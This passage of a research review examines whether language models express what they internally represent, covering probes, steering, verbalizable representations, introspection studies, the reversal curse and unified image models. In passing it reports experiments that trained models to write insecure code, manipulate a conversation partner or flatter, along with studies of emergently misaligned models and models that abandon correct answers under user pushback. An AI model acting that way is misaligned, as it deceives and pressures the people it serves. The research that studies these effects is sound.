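A judgement task gives the model everything it needs in the prompt. A factual question requires the model to retrieve something from its weights, which creates another opportunity for failure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge models encode but don't express. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones:

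$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

$K$ depends on how one scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either the probability of generating the answer or the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activity as it processes the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external score.

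The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. On average, $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms with the internal score than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

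One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Its probabilities therefore ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. When asked to check each answer, Gemma ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

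In this example and throughout the study, the probe gave a higher $K$ than asking the model to check an answer, and asking gave a higher $K$ than the probability of writing the answer. So some of the information in the model's activity is missing from its stated verdict, which is the recognition a user would observe, and more is missing from the answer it generates.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. A few of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking would sometimes put the correct answer first, especially when there are few wrong answers. But the probe is unlikely to have simply ranked answers higher if the model tends to give them. Its correct training examples were the models' own most likely answers, and favoring those would have lowered the rank of an answer the model never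 gave.

The probe examined activity from a run in which the answer was already in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represented the answer when given only the question and then lost it on the way to the output. Reading "Volvo Buses" may activate associations that the question alone does not. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) notes that models' recall of a fact depends on the direction of the relation, so a model might link the company to its bus without being able to recall the company from the bus. In that case, the fact would be in the weights, but the activity that marks "Volvo Buses" as correct would never have occurred in the run that produced "BMW".

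*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, and measured encoding by having each model complete a statement in a context like the one in which it probably met the fact during training. In the most capable models, popular facts were encoded only a few percentage points more often than obscure ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. The paper suggests that the right context may bring out knowledge that appears hidden. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own rare correct answers made its recall of those facts reliable without adding new information. The method needs the model to give the correct answer occasionally, so it would offer little help with answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts.

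Multiple-choice questions remove the problem of recall because the prompt contains the correct answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the first probe was still more accurate than the model's own answers on every benchmark. Some of this advantage may come from regularities in the benchmarks that the probe learned during training. The rest would come from information that is present in the model during the same run but doesn't determine its choice, which suggests a missing connection between that information and the output.

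### Questions that have no answer

Researchers found that a model could register that an invented place name was unfamiliar and still answer a question about it. Impossible questions in mathematics and programming allow a stricter version of that test, because formal rules determine which questions have no answer. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) compared matched pairs of possible and impossible questions in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

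They recorded each model's activity before it started to answer. To reduce interference from differences in topic and format, they removed the 100 main directions in which the answerable questions varied. From the remaining activity, they computed the mean difference between impossible and answerable questions. Activity along this direction separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.94. Missing information about whether a question is answerable is therefore not the main problem.

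Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.087, small but above chance. They conclude that models recognize the impossibility but don't pass that information to the refusal mechanism.

The small cosine depends partly on the method. Before Du and Hu removed the 100 directions, the average cosine was 0.24, and in one case it was 0.78. Those directions accounted for about 81% of this larger overlap on average. Du and Hu attribute that share to topic, format and sentence structure, which is plausible, but detection was almost as good without the removal (an AUC of 0.91). Refusal is also an odd standard of comparison, because a good answer about the cotangent of −540° says that it is undefined rather than declining to help.

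A second comparison avoids this difficulty. Among the impossible questions, Du and Hu contrasted those where the model pointed out the problem with those where it gave an answer anyway. The resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the refusal direction. Recognizing that a question is impossible and being about to mention it therefore overlap substantially, and neither has much to do with refusing a harmful request. (Refusals themselves may involve a similar division, since Du and Hu cite work by Wu and colleagues that separates recognition of harm from the act of refusing.)

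Steering showed that the recognition direction can influence the answer. In Mistral 7B, adding it made the model treat answerable questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions it had previously flagged, by a margin of 38 to 44 points. The results were less consistent in the other three models. In Qwen3 14B, steering worked for code but fell short for mathematics whether the direction was added or subtracted, and strong steering often produced garbled text. Where steering works, the representation that encodes the impossibility can drive the response, so the fault looks like a weak connection between a single representation and the output.

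*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studies longer mathematical problems made unsolvable by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradiction. One problem is to count the license plates with two different letters, with the added condition that the two letters are the same. Llama 3.1 8B worked through it and produced a number, although a probe on its activity classified the problem as unsolvable.

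Xiros and colleagues trained two probes on each of seven models, using activity from the solutions the models wrote. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable. The cosine similarity between the two probes ranged from 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.65 in Qwen3 30B. When the prompt mentioned that the problem might be unsolvable, only the verbalization probe changed its classification in 19% to 35% of cases, and only the knowledge probe did in 7% to 18%. The researchers conclude that a hint mostly changes a model's output, not its internal representation of whether the problem is solvable.

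The way the probes were trained favours this result. The knowledge probe was trained on data from all the prompts combined, and a problem's true status is the same under every prompt, so the probe learned to ignore differences between prompts. The verbalization probe was trained to predict the model's output, which did change with the prompt. The knowledge probes were also less accurate, with an AUC of only 0.66 in Llama, so Llama may lack some of the knowledge it seems to have but not express.

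In this study too, the effect of steering depended on the model. In Qwen3 4B, steering along both directions at once made the model more likely to declare a problem unsolvable. Unrestricted steering also made it abandon many problems it could otherwise solve, so Xiros and colleagues steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem. In Qwen3 30B, steering along the knowledge direction alone worked best. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the probes' readings as intended but had no measurable effect on the answers. The probes in those two models may have found a representation of the knowledge that later layers don't use.

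Earlier experiments on whether a passage contains the answer to a question give more direct evidence of a common state. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Xiros and colleagues, found a region of the activity space that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. When they erased it, models became worse at declining to answer. Removing the information behind recognition thus also damaged the output, as the read-out hypothesis predicts. Telling the model that a question might be unanswerable improved its abstention score by up to 80 points. The hint contains no information about any particular question, so the model must already have been able to tell many of them apart, and the hint gave it a reason to use that ability.

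### What a model is ready to say

The studies above compare what a probe can read with what a model says. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) starts from the other end and looks for the part of a model's activity that could turn into words. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers computed how a small change in the activity $h_\ell$ at one position affects the final activity there and at later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

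$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. On average over many contexts, activity along the vector for "Spanish" makes the model more likely to output "Spanish" now or later. The paper calls this method the Jacobian lens. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

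In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named the language. The researchers then swapped the activity along the "Spanish" and "French" vectors at the tokens of the question. When asked for the language of the passage, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

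This is one of the best candidates for two representations of a single concept. The state that lets the model name the language does not determine which language it writes in, even though the vector for "Spanish" was about equally active in both tasks. However, the exchange changed only two directions and left in place whatever else marks the passage as Spanish. Both abilities may draw on an earlier state that the experiment didn't alter. The result shows that not everything the model does with the language depends on the state it uses to name it, but it doesn't show that the model works out the language twice.

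A test with line lengths shows that a model can also use information that the lens doesn't detect. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the vectors that stand for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model seems to have one form of the count that it can use to break lines, and to produce a form it can name only when a task requires it.

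The nameable part of a concept, which the lens captures, is small. The researchers recorded the model's activity just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and this part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the recorded vectors. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced its choice with another. The replacement became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the captured part, but in 5% when they swapped only the rest, scaled to the same strength.

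This contrast is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers built the lens from directions that make the model output particular words. More surprisingly, the same part matters even when the model never outputs the word. To complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to use the concept of a spider without naming it. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 90 such prompts, exchanging the captured part of the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the rest from reactivating the captured part in later layers.

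These results could explain why a probe succeeds where the model fails. A probe can use any of the model's activity, while a spoken answer depends mainly on a small part of it. If a problem is unsolvable and the model represents this fact only in the rest of its activity, a probe will detect it but the model won't mention it. The fault would then be a missing connection between two forms of the same information. The paper doesn't test this for unsolvable problems, but researchers could do so by checking whether words such as "impossible" appear in the lens when a model declines to answer and are absent when it makes up a solution.

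Timing also matters in these larger models. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21 first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end. A component in the early layers that needed 42 would run too early to use it, just as the consistency heads do. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this problem by returning each result to the first layer as a token. Consistent with this, when the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position in Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on word problems fell much less if it wrote out its reasoning than if it answered directly.

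The same removal affected other tasks unevenly. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge sentiment and grammaticality, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It became much worse at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets, and fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Answering questions with several reasoning steps also suffered badly, although the answer is only a word or two, while ordinary text prediction mostly survived. The results therefore separate routine from flexible uses of information at least as much as reading from writing. Some of the difference may also reflect difficulty, because the spared tasks mostly require choosing among a few options or copying from the text, while the damaged ones require keeping track of more at once.

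## If one ability is trained, does the other follow?

Under the read-out hypothesis, training one ability should also change the other if the training changes the state they share. In the toy network with $u$ and $d$, retraining the first layer to flag a new kind of name would change both the verdict and the refusal, while raising the weight $g$ would change only the refusal.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people prefer, may work like the second change. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that this training suppressed toxic output but left the model's internal vectors for toxicity largely in place. So if such a model still recognizes toxic text as well as before, that doesn't show that it has separate pathways for recognizing and producing toxicity.

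In many training experiments, researchers teach a model to act in some way and then ask it to describe what it does. Description is an imperfect substitute for recognition, but it tests whether the model can use what it learned for more than producing the behaviour.

### A new word that the model can explain

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, kept every existing weight of Gemma 3 4B fixed and trained only the input vector of one new word. They added "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions and adjusted the vector until the model gave a certain kind of answer, such as a single sentence. The training data contained no definition of the word. Because only this vector changed, training couldn't build a second pathway for describing the word, and anything the model learned about it had to come from the same vector that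 produced the behaviour.

When the researchers asked about a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question". For the word that elicited single sentences, it gave the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. In a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4.

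The researchers turned this into a general check, the plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it and measured how much of the behaviour returned:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

The experiments tested single-word synonyms and long descriptions. To produce the long descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and Gemini summarized the answers as an instruction.

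| Trained behaviour | Vector started from | New word | Long description | Best synonym | Synonyms offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | "accurate" | 98% | 98% | 86% | statement, declaration, record, text |
| Short text | "accurate" | 105% | 110% | 58% | exact, precise, accurate, identical |
| Long text | "accurate" | 36% | 39% | 24% | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific |
| Flattery | "single" | 103% | 100% | 33% | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique |
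| Refusal | "single" | 95% | 76% | 44% | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional |
| Wrong answers | "single" | 103% | 127% | 24% | small, tiny, little, mini |
| Frequent use of "like" | "single" | 103% | 32% | 5% | solitary, lone, isolated, single |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 39% | |

The long descriptions probably overstate what the model can report. The prompts that asked about the word also requested the kind of answer it describes, so the word shaped the style of the replies. Gemini could have recognized flattery or incoherence from the style of the twelve replies, regardless of what they said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

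This is less likely with synonyms, but several seem to come from the word whose vector the researchers started from. "Solitary" and "lone" mean "single", and they had almost no effect on the use of "like". "Exact" and "precise" mean "accurate", and they shortened the answers, but asking for a precise answer would probably do that whatever the model had learned. The most convincing case is the word for single sentences. Its vector started from "accurate", but its most common synonym was "statement", which closed 86% of the gap.

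Nobody has established when a model can explain what it has learned in this way, as the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a model sometimes invented other new words when they asked it about a new one.

Learning can also carry over from description to behaviour. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained the vector of a new word only on definitions of a concept, again with the rest of the model fixed. The model then showed more of the matching behaviour when an instruction used the word, and less when the instruction negated it.

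### Describing a behaviour learned from examples

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, so it could teach a model a behaviour without enabling the model to describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this on open models, using three tasks from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to choose risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to manipulate a conversation partner into saying a secret word. The training examples never described the behaviour. They then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The answers fitted the trained behaviour 100% of the time for gambles, 82% for code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words.

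A much smaller change was almost enough. The researchers trained two vectors, $a$ and $b$, in one layer and left its original weights $W$ fixed:

$$h = Wx + \alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

Such an adapter can change the layer's output only along $b$. It produced fitting descriptions in 100%, 85%, 66% and 56% of answers. Adding a constant vector, learned from the same kind of examples, did about as well.

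One vector can thus affect both what a model chooses and how it describes its choices. However, a vector that makes everything related to risk more likely would have both effects even if the model had detected nothing about its own behaviour. The vectors for gambles and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and those from one task produced fitting descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. This suggests that each vector represents the subject of its task rather than a general ability of the model to describe itself.

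*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on trivia or code. The models described themselves as more harmful after this training, and as less harmful again after corrective training. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the models trained on code.

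### Could the model be guessing?

A model might describe itself correctly by using general knowledge about AI assistants or by inferring from its earlier answers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested the role of general knowledge with 12 models and nine evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. Each model then predicted its own rates.

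When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they actually did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. Models' ordinary self-descriptions therefore seem to consist mostly of general knowledge.

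Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved predictions of the kind it covered, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. But *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions adapted when their behaviour changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because the *Looking Inward* models predicted single responses, while theirs predicted how often they would do something across many situations. A single response depends on activity in the run that produces it, but no single run represents how often a model will do something across many situations.

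Random preferences can rule out general knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, including Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100 for qualities such as ceiling height, and showed the models only the resulting choices. A character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not guess the preferences from common sense.

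The researchers estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and asked the model how heavily it had weighed each quality. The stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated with these weights at 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models couldn't have inferred the weights from earlier choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

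The reports may still reflect stored knowledge about the model rather than monitoring of a decision as it happens, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They set a stricter standard for introspection, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. A shared representation doesn't require this, but choosing and reporting must use the same stored preferences, and behaviour alone can't show that they do.

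### When the report catches up with the choice

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for those preferences inside Qwen3-32B, again training the model only on choices. After 1,000 steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to use its preferences first and to report them later, through the same training.

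The difference seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. The researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later version relied on changes five to six layers earlier. They suspect that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use preferences only if they are available early enough. The small arithmetic models had a similar problem when they computed a sum too late to check the written one against it.

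A second experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model learned to choose according to the preferences but not to report them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which limited where the model could store the preferences, its reports became much more accurate, even though it had never practised reporting.

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether choices and reports relied on the same weights. They trained small adapters for new characters on top of the early and late versions of the 32B model, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to each task. They compared 64 adapters that all chose well, but only 32 of them reported accurately. The average cosine similarity between the contributions to the two tasks was 0.34 for the adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

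The researchers confirmed the difference by switching on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate group needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices for the same recovery. This is some of the strongest evidence that an ability carries over when the two tasks share what training has changed. However, 0.34 is far from complete overlap, and the scores did not fully separate the two groups. An accurate adapter with a low score might produce its reports through a separate mechanism.

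The result also depends on the model and the prompt. Among the Qwen models with all layers trained, only the largest regained accurate reports. The 4B and 8B models tended to report preferences opposite to those their choices showed, and the researchers can't explain why. In a single run, the 32B model could reason in writing before answering, and its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. This is weaker evidence of direct access, because the model may have worked through possible choices and inferred its preferences from them.

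### Facts that a model learns in one direction

Training on facts is a clear case where learning does not carry over. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". This teaches the model to write the description after reading the name. But it does not teach the model to write the name after reading the description, which it must do to answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?"

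When the description came before the name in training, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50% of the time and never gave the right name for a description. In that reversed test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Yet a model could reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt. The experiment shows that learning to respond to a name doesn't teach a model to produce that name from its description. It doesn't directly compare recognition with generation, because both directions require generation.

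*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the problem partly to the training objective. When a name comes before its description, next-token prediction trains a model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on text in both forward and reverse order, while keeping the words within names in their usual order. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

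Another remedy is to hide parts of a text and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on facts that the models saw in only one direction, alongside others that they saw in both. On the invented celebrities, BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45%. Both scored zero if training never hid the names that the reversed questions asked for, so the models had to practise producing those names.

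Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the successful models stored each fact once. They compared feed-forward activity at the point where a model fills in the answer. The activity for the two directions of a fact remained far apart, and a linear classifier found no distinctive relation between them. They concluded that the models probably store two entries for each fact. But there the model is about to give a name in one direction and a description in the other, so the activity would differ even if both answers came from a single entry. The evidence that each direction needs practice is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model stores them separately.

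### Training answers and verdicts to agree

Li and colleagues, who had measured how often models reject their own answers, also trained a model's generation and recognition to agree. They had the open model Alpaca-30B answer questions and then check its answers. They kept only the cases in which the answer and the verdict agreed, and trained the model on both the answers and the verdicts. Repeating this raised its consistency from 60% to 93% without any labelled data. Its answers improved and its verdicts became more accurate. It also became more consistent on writing styles that were absent from training, such as humour. Because the method trains both abilities, it can't show whether training only one would improve the other.

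A later method trains only the verdicts. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, took pairs of answers and trained the model to give a more confident "Yes" to the one it was more likely to write:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{likelier answer}) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{less likely answer})\big)$$

The loss is small when the verdicts follow this order. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.76 to 0.94 on questions about categories, such as what kind of thing a poodle is, while generation hardly changed. On trivia, generation became much worse. A measure that equals 100 when the correct answer always ranks first fell from 52.8 to 9.6. This decline was small in the Llama models.

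The method uses the model's own answers to set the target for its verdicts, so the training adds no new information that could improve generation. A lack of improvement is therefore not evidence that the two abilities use separate pathways. Generation got worse on trivia, which shows that training the verdicts changed weights that generation needs, but this could happen even if the model represented the facts separately for each ability.

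The gains in agreement spread unevenly to other tasks. Training on categories raised the correlation for synonyms and trivia by 0.12 to 0.20 in Gemma and Llama. Training on trivia lowered Gemma's correlation for categories and synonyms by about 0.2. In Llama, training on trivia raised the correlation for synonyms by 0.15 and left the one for categories almost unchanged.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, trained generation to follow verdicts instead. They first corrected a problem with the comparison. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good judge should accept both, but a model asked for an example will rarely write "oganesson". To separate validity from frequency, the researchers also measured how likely the model is to write each answer when asked for a wrong one:

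$$\log\frac{p(\text{valid})}{1-p(\text{valid})} \approx \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{asked for a right one}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{asked for a wrong one})$$

Suppose a model writes "helium" with probability 0.4 when asked for a noble gas and 0.004 when asked for something else. For "oganesson", the probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.000004. Both ratios are 100, so the corrected scores are equal. The formula assumes that frequency affects right and wrong answers alike, which the researchers can't verify.

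On a test of following instructions, part of the apparent gap disappeared without any training. Subtracting the log-probability of the answer without any question raised the correlation between generation and verdicts in Gemma 2 9B from 0.16 to 0.44. On programming problems, the same correction lowered the correlation in Gemma 4 31B from 0.34 to 0.22.

Training then improved generation scores on new prompts from the same tasks. On programming problems, the chance that Gemma 4 31B scored a correct program above an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%. Its verdicts also improved, but the training included labelled examples for both abilities, so this isn't evidence that training one ability improves the other. The researchers measured how the model ranked a fixed set of answers and did not show that its most likely answer improved.

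## What do models that both interpret and generate images show?

Unified multimodal models both answer questions about pictures and generate them, and most are built around a language model. Designers can choose how much recognition and generation share in these models by giving them one image encoder or two, and one set of weights or two, and can then compare the results. In a language model, researchers can only measure how much the two abilities share. Unified models also avoid a weakness of the image experiments in *The Generative AI Paradox*, where one system generated the pictures and others judged them.

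### A generator is also a classifier

Probability theory gives one reason to expect a link between the two abilities. If a model provides the probability of an image $x$ for each label $c$, Bayes' rule turns it into a classifier:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c)\,p(x \mid c)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

Suppose a photo shows a large white dog, and the model assigns the photo four times the probability under the label "Great Pyrenees" as under "Samoyed". If the two breeds are equally common, the probability that the dog is a Great Pyrenees is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If Samoyeds are eight times as common, that probability falls to 4/(4 + 8) ≈ 0.33, and Samoyed becomes the better guess.

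Diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, don't provide $p(x \mid c)$ directly. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), which uses the same two breeds as an example, replaces it with an estimate based on the task these models learn in training. Researchers add noise $\epsilon$ to the photo and have the model predict that noise once for each label:

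$$\log p(x \mid c) \approx \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the photo with noise of level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $w_t$ is the weight given to each noise level. If all labels are equally common, the predicted label is the one with the lowest average error. An error lower by ln 4 ≈ 1.39 corresponds to the photo being four times as probable under that label.

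This worked on existing image generators without any further training. A parallel paper, *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), used a $w_t$ chosen to resemble a weighting fitted to labelled images from one dataset, so labels played a small part. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. According to *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024), the 2023 methods run the model thousands of times to classify one image. It proposes estimating the probability of an image under each label with a statistical model that needs much less computation.

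The Bayes link shows that what a model learns for generation can be enough for recognition, but not that the model uses the same internal state for both. The model receives a candidate label in every run, and the classification comes from comparing the runs outside the network. A unified model could answer questions about dogs through a separate pathway that this method never uses.

### Why one picture gets two codes

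To answer a question about a photo, a model needs to represent that it shows a dog on grass, but rarely the position of each hair. It needs both to generate the photo. Designers have therefore tended to use different image codes for the two tasks. They use the abstract output of a vision transformer trained to match pictures with language for recognition, and often use a variational autoencoder (VAE) for generation. A VAE compresses a picture into a code from which a decoder can rebuild it.

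A representation shared between recognition and generation can serve both badly. In *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a recognition encoder to support image reconstruction too. Its deeper layers became more similar to its first layer and encoded meaning less well. The researchers attribute this to the need to preserve fine detail all the way to the last layer, which left less room for abstraction.

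Three designs deal with this conflict in different ways.

*Janus* (2024) uses the same language model weights to interpret and generate images, but encodes the images differently for each task. When the model interprets an image, a recognition encoder converts it into vectors for the language model. When it generates one, the language model produces image tokens one at a time, and a second encoder feeds them back in.

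BAGEL, described in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), has one set of transformer weights for recognition and another for generation. Each token uses only one set, but at every layer it can attend to all earlier tokens, including those that used the other set, so the generation weights can use anything the recognition weights have computed for those tokens. BAGEL also encodes images separately for the two tasks, with a vision transformer for recognition and a VAE for generation, as *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025) explains.

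*HiUni* (Baidu's ERNIE Team, 2026) passes both finished pictures and the noisy pictures it is still drawing through the same vision transformer and language model. Recognition and drawing separate only at the end, where one component outputs words and another outputs pixels. A small bypass carries raw pixels directly to the pixel component. Removing it lowered the drawing score from 0.314 to 0.267 but hardly changed recognition. In the full model, the bypass contributed most in the last steps of drawing, when the picture was almost free of noise.

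### Where the two abilities help or hinder each other

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared such designs under matched conditions in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They started each model from the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and had it read and write raw pixels so no pretrained image encoder could influence the result. They then trained versions on recognition, generation, or both.

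In the dense design, all tokens use the language model's weights. The second design sends every image token through a new branch, whether the model is interpreting the image or generating it. The third uses the new branch only for images the model is generating.

| Design | Trained on | Reading text in images | Visual and spatial questions | Drawing what the prompt asks | Predicted human preference |
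|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One ability | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| Dense | Both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Branch for all images | One ability | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Branch for all images | Both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Branch for drawing only | Both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

In the dense design, training on both abilities helped recognition a little and hurt generation. The harm was mainly to image quality, since the score for matching the prompt barely changed. In the design with a branch for all images, generation improved and recognition got worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ability better suited to the shared weights comes to dominate them.

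The third design avoided both losses. If it were trained on recognition alone, it would never use its extra branch, so it would be identical to the dense model trained the same way. Its scores of 72.09 and 62.38 can therefore be compared with that model's 71.96 and 60.72, and the gain in recognition is small. The third design was also given extra training in rebuilding partly hidden pictures, which may account for some of the gain.

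Probes showed that learning each ability changed the model's internal activity. In the dense design, classifiers trained on the jointly trained model's activity were better at identifying objects, outlining them and estimating depth than classifiers trained on the recognition-only model's activity. The difference was clearest in the early and middle layers. In the design with a branch for all images, joint training made the activity for generated pictures more similar in structure to the activity for their captions. Both results are correlational, but they are consistent with the changes in the scores.

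The ERNIE Team found a similar imbalance. A dense model trained on both abilities scored 65.04 on recognition, against 64.58 for a model trained only on recognition. It scored 0.314 on generation, against 0.390 for a model trained only on generation. All three models had the same number of training steps, so the joint model probably trained less on generation than the generation-only model did. In a comparison of smaller models, separate weights raised the generation score from 0.291 to 0.345 and left recognition almost unchanged (58.55 against 59.23).

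Such interference shows that the two abilities compete for the same weights, but they could do so without sharing any concepts. Wu and colleagues therefore also used the third design to test tasks that need the same knowledge to interpret images and to generate them.

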